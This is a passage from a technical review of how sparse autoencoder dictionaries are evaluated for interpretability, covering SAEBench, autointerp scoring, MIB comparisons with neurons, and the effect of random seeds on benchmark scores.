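A typical detection test would barely reveal the problem. It might use 100 texts on which the latent fires and 100 random texts on which it doesn't. The judge says yes to 80 of the firing texts. Only 800 of the 99,750 non-firing texts mention a river, so the random sample will contain about one, and the judge says yes to that too. Measured precision is 80/81, or 99%, and the judge gets 179 of 200 answers right. If the researchers replaced the random texts with 100 non-firing texts about calm rivers, the judge would say yes to all of them. Precision would fall to 80/180, or 44%, and only 80 of 200 answers would be right.

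Descriptions that are too broad seem to be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the test data follows "Hello", the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers turned descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with where the latents fired. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons by requiring each neuron to fire on all texts about the stated concept and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

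### Strong and weak activations

A description can also fit a latent's strongest activations but miss the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from the strongest examples with descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations. Those written from the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts on which the latent didn't fire, but their accuracy fell faster on weak activations. Those written from the whole range covered more of the activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

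If researchers both write and test descriptions on the strongest examples, they won't notice what the descriptions leave out. In the river example, such a test would contain no burst pipes, and measured recall would rise from 80% to 100%. Bricken and colleagues found that strong activations matched their interpretations better than weak ones did. They suggest that a latent's direction may lie at a slight angle to the true feature. If so, the weak activations are evidence of a flaw in the dictionary, and tests should include them.

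A low score doesn't always mean a latent is hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was 0.6, and no simple description covers the texts on which it fires, but its effect on the output is easy to describe. To separate problems like these, *FADE* (2025) replaces the single score with four, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Together they cover the description, the latent's response to examples of the concept, and its effect on what the model writes.

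### Latents that miss their own concept

The 20% precision in the river example may mean that the description is too broad for a latent that detects floods, or that the latent is a poor river detector that misses 80% of rivers. An auditor would want to know which, because a better description would fix only the first problem.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the ambiguity by leaving out the description. They show a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and have it write 10 new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. Ten passages give only a rough estimate for a single latent. A latent that would fire on 70% of such passages in the long run scores 0.5 or less about 15% of the time.

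They measured sensitivity in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on autointerp, the usual measure, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the passages that should have made them fire. These included 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

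The new passages could have caused this, so Tian and colleagues had human annotators check them blind. The annotators judged 79% of the passages that had failed to trigger a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did trigger it. The check rules out careless writing, but not a pattern that people don't notice. The base64 latent that fires only on strings encoding readable text would probably fail this test, because an annotator can't tell those strings from others by eye.

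Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell in every design tested, including the Matryoshka SAE, which is meant to reduce such problems. But Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries get higher autointerp scores, so someone choosing a dictionary size would pick a larger one by autointerp score and a smaller one by sensitivity. The real decline may differ from the measured one, because the method needs latents that fire fairly often and still fire on shortened passages. This requirement excluded 51% of latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, including the rare ones that an auditor may care about most.

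### How often each latent fires

Papers usually report the average autointerp score of a random sample of latents, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens counts the same as one that fires on a handful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in March 2025 that one can exploit this. For example, nearly every latent in a huge dictionary could detect one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does the rest of the reconstruction. The dictionary's average score would be excellent, although its interpretable latents would explain very little of the model's activity.

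They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_M s_M) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

Here s is a latent's autointerp score, p is the share of tokens on which it fires, and the p's add up to L0. The result is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings in a text, which is close to the average score of the active latents a person would read on an ordinary prompt.

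Weighting latents by how often they fire can reverse a ranking. Suppose dictionary A has 990 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and 10 that each fire on 50% of tokens and score 0.1. Dictionary B has 1,000 latents that each fire on 0.6% of tokens and score 0.7. Both have an L0 of about 6. A has the higher plain average, 0.89 to B's 0.70. But A's 10 frequent latents account for about 5 of the 6 firings on an average token, so its weighted score is (0.99 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/5.99 = 0.23, while B's is still 0.70.

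Smith and colleagues compared several designs on Gemma 2 9B, including a JumpReLU SAE with an extra penalty on latents that fire very often. The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher. The weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs, but at high L0 they rose for the penalized variant, which also tended to score higher than the standard JumpReLU SAE. Gated SAEs scored highest at low L0. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether to call the variant an improvement, since frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has yet learned to interpret.

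For auditing, the weighted score has the same weakness as average reconstruction error, because a latent for a rare, dangerous behaviour hardly affects either. The weighted score is useful for reading what a model is doing on a typical prompt. For finding unusual latents in a dictionary, the unweighted average is more informative, and the scores of the rare latents alone are better still.

### Scoring without a judge

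*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses no language model as a judge, which makes the test cheap and exactly repeatable. GPT-4.1 wrote its 5,000 pairs of stories, and the two stories in each pair share a subject but differ sharply in perspective or implication. For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over each story. The contrast score is the largest difference between the two stories for any latent, and the independence score is the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the stories. The benchmark adds these two scores and subtracts a penalty for having too many active latents.

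The resulting ranking of 48 SAEs had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the autointerp scores from SAEBench. But Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to make the two rankings agree, apparently using the same SAEs. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55, which is a better estimate of what the stories contribute. Because SAEBench's scores come from a model judge, a ranking that matched them perfectly would also reproduce that judge's systematic errors.

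CE-Bench also relies on the single most responsive latent for each part of its score, so a dictionary with a few sharp latents and thousands of muddled ones could score well. CE-Bench is a quick way to screen dictionaries, but it produces no descriptions and can't help explain what a particular latent means.

### Why readable latents still matter

Autointerp scores can be high for latents from randomly initialised networks, and they don't reliably predict which latents are good for steering a model. But they measure how accurately a description predicts when a latent fires, which is useful to auditors because an accurate description can lead them to something worth investigating.

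While training classifiers to detect harmful requests, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. When they looked at the data, they saw that only the harmless set contained questions, and they corrected the flaw. They doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data, though they mention that another group found similar flaws by looking at the texts on which a probe responded most strongly.

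Better descriptions may make latents easier to understand, even when the dictionary stays the same. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free prose with a structured language for describing latents. Its descriptions were as accurate as prose ones, and more concise and consistent. In user studies, they helped people form accurate ideas of what latents do.

For this purpose, precision and recall matter more than the overall score. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "floods" would miss the latent in the example above, because its description mentions only rivers. An auditor who searched for "rivers" would find it, but might wrongly conclude that a text had nothing to do with rivers because the latent did not activate on it.

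## What benchmark suites measure

Reconstruction figures and autointerp scores each measure only one aspect of a dictionary, so some researchers run a fixed set of tests on every dictionary they compare. The best-known set is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025 and Chanin describes as the de facto standard. Two of its eight metrics are loss recovered, which measures reconstruction, and an autointerp score. The other six test how the dictionary represents something that people chose in advance, such as a person's profession or the first letter of a word.

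SAEBench's autointerp test is a form of detection. GPT-4o mini describes each of 1,000 latents, then uses each description to predict which of 14 texts make the latent fire. Four of the texts do make it fire, and the other ten are random. A judge that always answered no would be right on about 10 of the 14, or 71%, because few latents fire on random texts. Chanin measured a score of 0.84 for a standard Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents. That is less than half the way from 0.71 to a perfect score.

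### Sparse probing

k-sparse probing tests whether a dictionary concentrates a concept in a few latents. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text. They include recognising a person's profession from a short biography, the sentiment of an Amazon review, the topic of a news article and the programming language of a piece of code.

For each task, the benchmark averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each text. It picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a classifier on those latents alone with 4,000 examples, and measures its accuracy on 1,000 others. Karvonen and colleagues run the test with one, two and five latents but focus on the single-latent test, since a human reader would like each concept to have a single latent.

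The Gemma Scope dictionary that Chanin tested scored 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five. Karvonen and colleagues got about 0.65 at the same layer with single coordinates of the activation vector instead of latents. The classifier learns its threshold, so the test doesn't penalise a latent for firing weakly on unrelated texts.

### Absorption

The absorption metric adapts the first-letter test described earlier. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues originally counted a case of absorption only if switching off the absorbing latent made the model worse at spelling. That works only in the early and middle layers, because the model later copies the letter information to another token. SAEBench looks at the activations instead, so it can test any layer:

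1. It trains a linear probe for each letter, whose direction serves as the true one.
2. It finds the main latents for that letter. These are the best single latent and any further ones that each raise the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splitting, such as separate latents for capital and small letters.
3. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, it checks whether the main latents account for everything the activation vector contains along the probe's direction. If they fall short, it adds up what other latents contribute.

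The score for a word is then

absorption = A / (A + M)

where M is the main latents' contribution along the probe's direction and A is the other latents' contribution. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and a latent for "short" contributes 4, the score is 0.8. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe gets right, and Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus this figure so that higher is better.

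The published settings count any other latent that contributes positively, however little. An earlier test version, from December 2024, required an absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the activation along the probe. The published version detects partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together, but it probably also counts some accidental overlap between directions.

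### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether someone can change one fact in a model without disturbing related facts. Jing Huang and others designed it in 2024 to compare interpretability methods in general, and SAEBench applies it to dictionaries. The standard example is to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

The benchmark runs the model on a prompt about Paris and a prompt about Tokyo, and encodes the last token of each name with the SAE. It then replaces some of the Paris latents' values with the Tokyo values, decodes the result and puts it back into the model, which completes a sentence such as "Paris is in the country of". The benchmark chooses which latents to copy by training a mask, a yes-or-no choice for each latent, on 7,000 examples.

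The cause score is how often the targeted fact changes as intended, and the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two. SAEBench applies the test to cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its average is 0.5. The average is therefore hard to interpret without the two separate scores. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports an isolation score of 0.985 and a cause score of 0.002 for a Gemma-2-2B dictionary trained on the output of one feed-forward layer. The average is 0.49, although the edit almost never worked. The Gemma Scope dictionary that Chanin tested, which covers the residual stream, had an average of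 0.71 and a cause score of 0.68, so its edits usually worked.

### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures how well a dictionary helps remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The test selects latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. With a good dictionary, this lowers the model's accuracy on WMDP-bio but not on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history.

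The benchmark tries 16 combinations of settings for the number of latents, the strength of the intervention and how often a latent may fire on Wikipedia. It discards any combination that lowers accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and reports the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest. To reduce noise, it uses only questions that the original model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options.

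### Removing a concept

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents removes a concept. It automates a method by Samuel Marks and others in which a person examines the latents that a classifier relies on and switches off the irrelevant ones.

One version uses biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier that should learn the profession also learns gender. SAEBench ranks the latents by how much they contribute to a separate probe for gender and sets the top ones to zero, usually 20. It then tests the classifier on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. The score is

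SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the deletion, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the profession directly.

Suppose the balanced set has 1,000 biographies, half of which fit the stereotype. The biased classifier gets 475 of the stereotypical half right but only 175 of the other half, so A_base is 0.65. A classifier trained directly on the profession reaches 0.95. After the benchmark deletes 20 gender latents, the biased classifier gets 470 and 270 right, respectively, so A_abl is 0.74. The score is (0.74 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65) = 0.30, so the deletion achieved 30% of the possible improvement.

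A dictionary can score poorly in two ways. If it spreads gender over 200 latents, deleting 20 leaves most of the signal, and accuracy might rise only to 0.67, for a score of 0.07. If it has a latent for "female nurse", deleting that latent also removes evidence about the profession, and accuracy might fall to 0.62, for a score of −0.10. The Gemma Scope dictionary in Chanin's tests scored 0.17 with 10 latents deleted and 0.35 with 500, so even the larger deletion achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

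Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea without biased data. The benchmark trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. It deletes the latents that matter most for one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the average damage to the others. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 3, the score is 0.17. (The formula printed in the paper would make this −0.17, but the reported scores are positive.)

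Karvonen and colleagues chose deletion for both tests because it is stricter than steering. Steering a few latents strongly can change what a model does even if the concept is spread over many others. Deletion removes a concept completely only if the deleted latents include all the ones that carry it.

### How the designs ranked

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs using the six designs described earlier and a seventh, p-annealing, which is a ReLU variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. Each was trained on a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Training used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, so differences in training data can't explain differences in the scores.

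The Matryoshka SAE did best overall. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, it led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. (In a summary for the website Neuronpedia, Karvonen and colleagues call it only "near best" on sparse probing.) Its reconstruction was worse. At an L0 below 100, it ranked fifth on the sparsity–fidelity frontier, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, in that order, and ahead of p-annealing and then ReLU.

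The Matryoshka SAE led on five of eight metrics, with large leads of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. But that count makes the result sound broader than it is, because all five metrics give higher scores to a dictionary that keeps a known concept in its own small group of latents. SCR and TPP are also closely related. A suite with four reconstruction metrics and one for absorption would have favoured BatchTopK. In a later audit, Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all because they are too unreliable. The Matryoshka SAE still leads on the other three metrics, which are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

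At an L0 above 200, the Matryoshka SAE often lost its lead. The ReLU SAE was worst on loss recovered and trailed the other designs on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. However, large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest single-latent probing scores. The other designs were often hard to tell apart except on reconstruction, which most of them were meant to improve.

### Larger dictionaries

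When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000, loss-recovered and autointerp scores generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. SCR scores fell for most designs but rose for the Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs, though the ReLU SAE still had the lowest scores. As the Gemma Scope dictionaries grew to a million latents, reconstruction and autointerp improved, but absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

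Feature splitting may explain why most designs get worse as the dictionary grows. If a larger dictionary divides "female" into many narrow latents, deleting 20 of them removes less of the concept. Most designs still got worse with size when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, which suggests the decline isn't just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They attribute it to splitting and absorption, which would also account for the Matryoshka SAE's advantage, since its training preserves general latents alongside specific ones.

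The larger dictionaries might also have needed more training. Every SAE was trained on the same amount of text, whatever its size, and Karvonen and colleagues say that longer training may be worthwhile for large ones. Most metrics showed most of their improvement within the first 50 million of the 500 million tokens, but this result comes from dictionaries with 16,000 latents, not the largest ones.

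### Sparsity and model size

The best L0 depends on the task. Autointerp scores are often best at a low L0, while scores for reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and TPP improve as L0 rises. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be best in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, possibly because dictionaries with a low L0 mix concepts, as described earlier. But SCR also measures separation, and its scores weren't highest at such a high L0. If two tests of nearly the same property rank different dictionaries highest, the scores on at least one of them must depend on something else.

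The rankings also changed with the model. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results resembled those for Gemma-2-2B, but the results for SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially, and the Matryoshka SAE no longer led on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work, so they rely on Gemma-2-2B. That is reasonable, but Gemma-2-2B is also small by current standards, and the rankings could change again in a model large enough to need a safety audit.

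To check the metrics, Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on two copies of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with its random initial weights. Dictionaries for the trained copy scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly higher on autointerp. Dictionaries for the random copy scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because TPP measures changes in a probe's accuracy and the random copy's probes were less accurate to begin with.

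### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight metrics into one number, mainly because people want different things from a dictionary. Someone who reads latents by hand may care most about autointerp, while someone who wants to replace part of a model with the dictionary's reconstruction needs low error. Any overall score would require an arbitrary choice of how to weight these needs.

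The metrics also differ in scale and noise. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.35 on SCR and 0.72 on sparse probing, and dictionary B scores 0.20 and 0.78. A has the higher average, 0.535 to 0.49. But if sparse-probing scores for all dictionaries lie between 0.70 and 0.80 while SCR scores range from 0 to 0.50, B's lead on probing is 60% of the range and A's lead on SCR is 30%. Rescaling both metrics to their ranges would put B ahead. Rescaling would also magnify the noise in sparse probing, where a difference of 0.06 is large.

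Without an overall score, though, researchers can choose which metrics to emphasise. A paper can present a new design as an improvement even if it leads on only two of eight metrics.

### What the suite leaves out

The tests that use labeled data cover very few concepts. With k = 1, sparse probing examines at most 35 of a dictionary's 65,000 latents. The absorption test covers 26 letters, RAVEL covers six facts about cities and laureates, and SCR covers two unwanted signals, gender and sentiment. Loss recovered and autointerp don't have this limit, but they don't show whether the dictionary separates its concepts properly.

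Unlearning is the only one of the eight tests that directly concerns a safety problem, but Gemma-2-2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of the existing sets of unlearning questions. Gemma Scope dictionaries of every size also scored close to zero at the last layer that Karvonen and colleagues examined in each Gemma 2 model.

All six tests also use labelled examples or a collection of biology texts to specify what to look for. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour has no such guide. A good SAEBench score is evidence that a dictionary isolates common, clearly defined concepts. That is a reasonable basis for preferring the dictionary for an audit, but the suite doesn't test whether it includes rare concepts or helps anyone find them.

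Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's own tasks. On RAVEL, for instance, a supervised method that learns its own directions from labelled examples reached 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the Gemma Scope dictionary in Chanin's tests. Karvonen and colleagues keep such tasks because they want a varied set, and because some, like sparse probing, are meant to diagnose dictionaries rather than solve a practical problem. This is a sound reason if the aim is to rank dictionaries against each other, but the top score among SAEs doesn't show that an SAE is the right tool for the task.

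### Changes to SAEBench

The test version from December 2024 reported that the ReLU SAE had less absorption than newer designs, and presented this as a hidden drawback of optimising reconstruction. By March 2025, the benchmark's developers had improved the way they trained ReLU SAEs, and the ReLU SAE now had the most absorption. They believe the earlier figure was low because many of the old dictionary's latents were dead, meaning that they never fired. That would mean the apparent advantage came from a defect in training and not from the design.

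The March version also added the Matryoshka SAE and results for RAVEL, which *SAE Bench*, the suite's download page on PyPI, had listed as under development in an early release. Before adding the Matryoshka SAE, Karvonen and colleagues had concluded that no combination of size and sparsity did well on every metric. They now suggest that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150 might do so.

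The current release on PyPI includes a second sparse-probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five. The datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that SAE-based probes didn't consistently beat simpler ones. The new test also trains its classifier differently, using a penalty that favors fewer latents and searching for the best penalty strength. Chanin found this test the most reliable of the metrics he audited. The code is also available separately on PyPI as *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which can run ordinary probes on the raw activations for comparison.

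Scores from the two probing tests aren't interchangeable. Using a single latent from the same Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin measured 0.72 on the original test and 0.76 on the new one. With five latents, the scores were 0.85 on the original and 0.80 on the new one. A paper that reports "SAEBench sparse probing" therefore needs to specify which test it used and how many latents. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports the two tests separately, with between 1 and 32 latents on the original.

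### Comparing dictionaries with neurons

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also ranks them against other ways of dividing up a model's activations. It starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes to solve a task. When adding 17 and 25, for example, the model might carry a 1. The benchmark takes the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry and replaces it with the corresponding part from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If this is the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

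They compared five ways of choosing what to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions from labelled examples. Three others use labelled examples only to select from units that already exist: single coordinates of the activation vector, which the benchmark calls neurons; the directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA); and latents from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. The fifth swaps the whole activation vector. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on two tasks, averaged over layers:

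| What is swapped | Science quiz: answer | Science quiz: position of answer | City: continent | City: country | City: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 88% | 76% | 75% | 57% | 62% |
| Neurons | 82% | 63% | 66% | 53% | 54% |
| PCA directions | 78% | 64% | 63% | 47% | 50% |
| SAE latents | 70% | 54% | 64% | 49% | 53% |
| Whole vector | 63% | 43% | 48% | 49% | 45% |

SAE latents did no better than neurons on any of these five variables, and did clearly worse on the quiz. On the addition task, every method performed at chance in Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because the model doesn't carry a 1 in the way the hypothesis assumes. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents generally fail to improve on neurons as units of analysis. DAS has an unfair advantage over SAEs because it learns directions for the specific variable, but comparing SAE latents with neurons is fair because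 both methods use the same labels to select from existing units.

In SAEBench, by contrast, latents beat neurons on autointerp and beat single coordinates at sparse probing. The two results are compatible if SAEs gather a concept into fewer units without capturing more of what the model uses. Sparse probing allows only a few units, so a dictionary scores better if it concentrates a concept. MIB trains its selection of units to make the swaps succeed, so it can combine many neurons that each hold a little of the information. Concentrating a concept would still help someone who reads latents one by one, but it might not help someone who only wants to control a known variable.

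MIB has an open leaderboard, and a 2025 competition invited new entries. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered two methods for finding variables. Both extended DAS and raised the score for a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. No team entered a new SAE. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible methods can learn a variable from the labels even if the model doesn't use it, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better account of the model.

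Ye and colleagues used SAEBench's metrics to compare SAEs trained on a feed-forward layer's output with the layer's own units, treated as latents. A feed-forward layer already works somewhat like a dictionary because it computes a list of unit activations and adds up one output vector for each unit, weighted by its activation. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, sparse-probing accuracy was 0.85 for the SAE, 0.85 for a transcoder and 0.83 for the model's own units. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE and the units both scored 0.88. Inspecting features by hand, Ye and colleagues found recognisable concepts about as easily in the units as in the SAE. They argue that papers on new dictionaries should include the model's own units as a baseline.

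The model's units also had almost no absorption, scoring 0.000 against 0.087 for the SAE in Gemma-2-2B. This is limited evidence in their favour, because absorption results from training for sparsity, which the units never went through. A randomly initialised model scored 0.007, so units that represent nothing useful can also get a near-perfect score. The random model also reached 0.80 on sparse probing, so the gap there between the SAE and the trained model's units is small compared with the score random units can reach.

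Other researchers have found a clearer advantage for learned dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) summarises earlier work in which dictionary features scored as more interpretable than neurons, with transcoders ahead of SAEs, but argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". The size of the advantage may depend partly on which part of the model the dictionary is trained on. Ye and colleagues studied feed-forward layers, where neurons are natural units, while SAEBench's main dictionaries cover the residual stream, where single coordinates are a much weaker alternative.

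## Whether scores and dictionaries repeat

Chance affects comparisons of dictionaries in two ways. Running a benchmark again on the same dictionary gives a slightly different score, because parts of the benchmark are random, such as which latents are described. Training again with the same recipe gives a different dictionary, because an SAE starts from random weights. A starting number called the seed determines the random choices in both cases, so researchers can measure the effect of chance by changing only the seed.

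### The same dictionary, scored again

Chanin ran six of the SAEBench tests five times each, with a new seed each time, on the Gemma Scope dictionary whose scores appeared earlier. The dictionary never changed, so any variation in its scores is noise. These are some of the results, with the standard deviation also shown as a percentage of the mean:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | As % of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
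|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing, original test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two dictionaries must score, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be noise. Suppose two dictionaries are equally good and a single score has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and 95% of the time it stays within 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.77σ. But Chanin had to estimate σ from five runs, and so few runs can easily give too low a figure. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78, a value from the t distribution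 with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs. With s as the estimated standard deviation,

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose one dictionary beats another by 0.02 on two metrics. On the 113-dataset probing test, that is 2.5 times the minimum reliable difference, so the gap is probably real. On TPP with 50 latents deleted, it is a quarter of the minimum, so we can't tell from it which dictionary is better. Relative to its scores, TPP is even noisier with 10 latents deleted, where the minimum reliable difference was about 0.039 and the mean score was 0.025.

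Averaging S runs per dictionary changes the √2 in the formula to √(2/S) and gives the t value 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This lowers the minimum to about 2.3s with three runs and about 1.5s with five. (Chanin prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from his formula.) Reducing the random choices also helps. When Chanin tested the same 1,000 latents every time instead of drawing new ones, the standard deviation of the autointerp score fell from 0.004 to 0.002.

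These thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries. SCR with 500 latents deleted varied by 6% of its mean on the Gemma Scope dictionary but by 27% on one for GPT-2. With a 95% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good dictionaries will also show a false difference. If SAEBench's seven designs were equally good, comparing all 21 pairs on a single metric would still produce about one false difference.

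### Scores during training

A quality score should rise as a dictionary trains. Chanin checked this with two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries, training each on 1.5 billion tokens and testing it at 28 points during training. Most metrics rose, but SCR and TPP often fell. TPP fell for all four dictionaries when the benchmark deleted 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries at every setting. With 20 latents deleted, their SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens, or about 0.1 over the run, which is about three times the minimum reliable difference.

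Chanin concludes that these metrics respond to something other than quality. A fault in the metrics is the more likely explanation for a falling score, because SCR and TPP also did poorly in his tests on artificial data with known features. But a falling score could also reflect a real decline in one respect, for example if longer training spread a concept over more latents.

A metric can give consistent scores when rerun and still distinguish poorly between dictionaries. The autointerp score hardly changed when Chanin reran it, but its spread across the four dictionaries was only 1.8 times its fluctuation within a single training run. The same ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for the 113-dataset probing test and 14.2 for MSE.

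### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Researchers usually compare small changes to a design. Chanin's test of four Matryoshka variants, described earlier, checks whether metrics can detect such changes. The variants differed in how many nested subsets of latents each training step used. He measured each run at nine points and split the variation in every metric into three parts:

variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_time)

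V_variant is the variance between the variants' average scores, V_seed is the variance between training seeds of the same variant, and V_time is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as his threshold.

Seven of the 34 metrics passed. Three of them, MSE, explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions, measure nearly the same thing and had shares of about 0.4. The fraction of latents that ever fire had the highest share, 0.78. The others were the RAVEL average (0.25) and the 113-dataset probing test with one latent (0.27) and five (0.25). In the original probing test with one latent, the variant accounted for only 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. If a researcher ran each variant once and chose one by that score, the choice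 would depend mostly on the seed.

On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. This would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it isn't evidence that those nine metrics are especially flawed. The low shares don't prove that the other metrics are insensitive, either. The variants differ consistently in reconstruction but may be equally good in other respects, in which case a metric of those respects should show no difference. Either way, a win by one of these variants in a single run is poor evidence that it is better.

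Chanin also ranked the dictionaries by each metric and computed the rank correlation between every pair of metrics, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, which differed greatly, and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. The original probing test's rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Individual correlations are coarse with only four dictionaries, since swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8, but the 0.08 average covers many pairs of metrics. When designs differ only slightly, the choice of metric largely determines which one ranks first.

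### The same recipe, trained again

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To match them, researchers measure the cosine similarity between the directions of latents in the two dictionaries, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

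For example, suppose latent A₁ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents B₁ and B₂ of another dictionary, and A₂ has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 with them. Both are closest to B₁. Pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total similarity of 1.0. Pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives 1.65, so the algorithm selects the second pairing.

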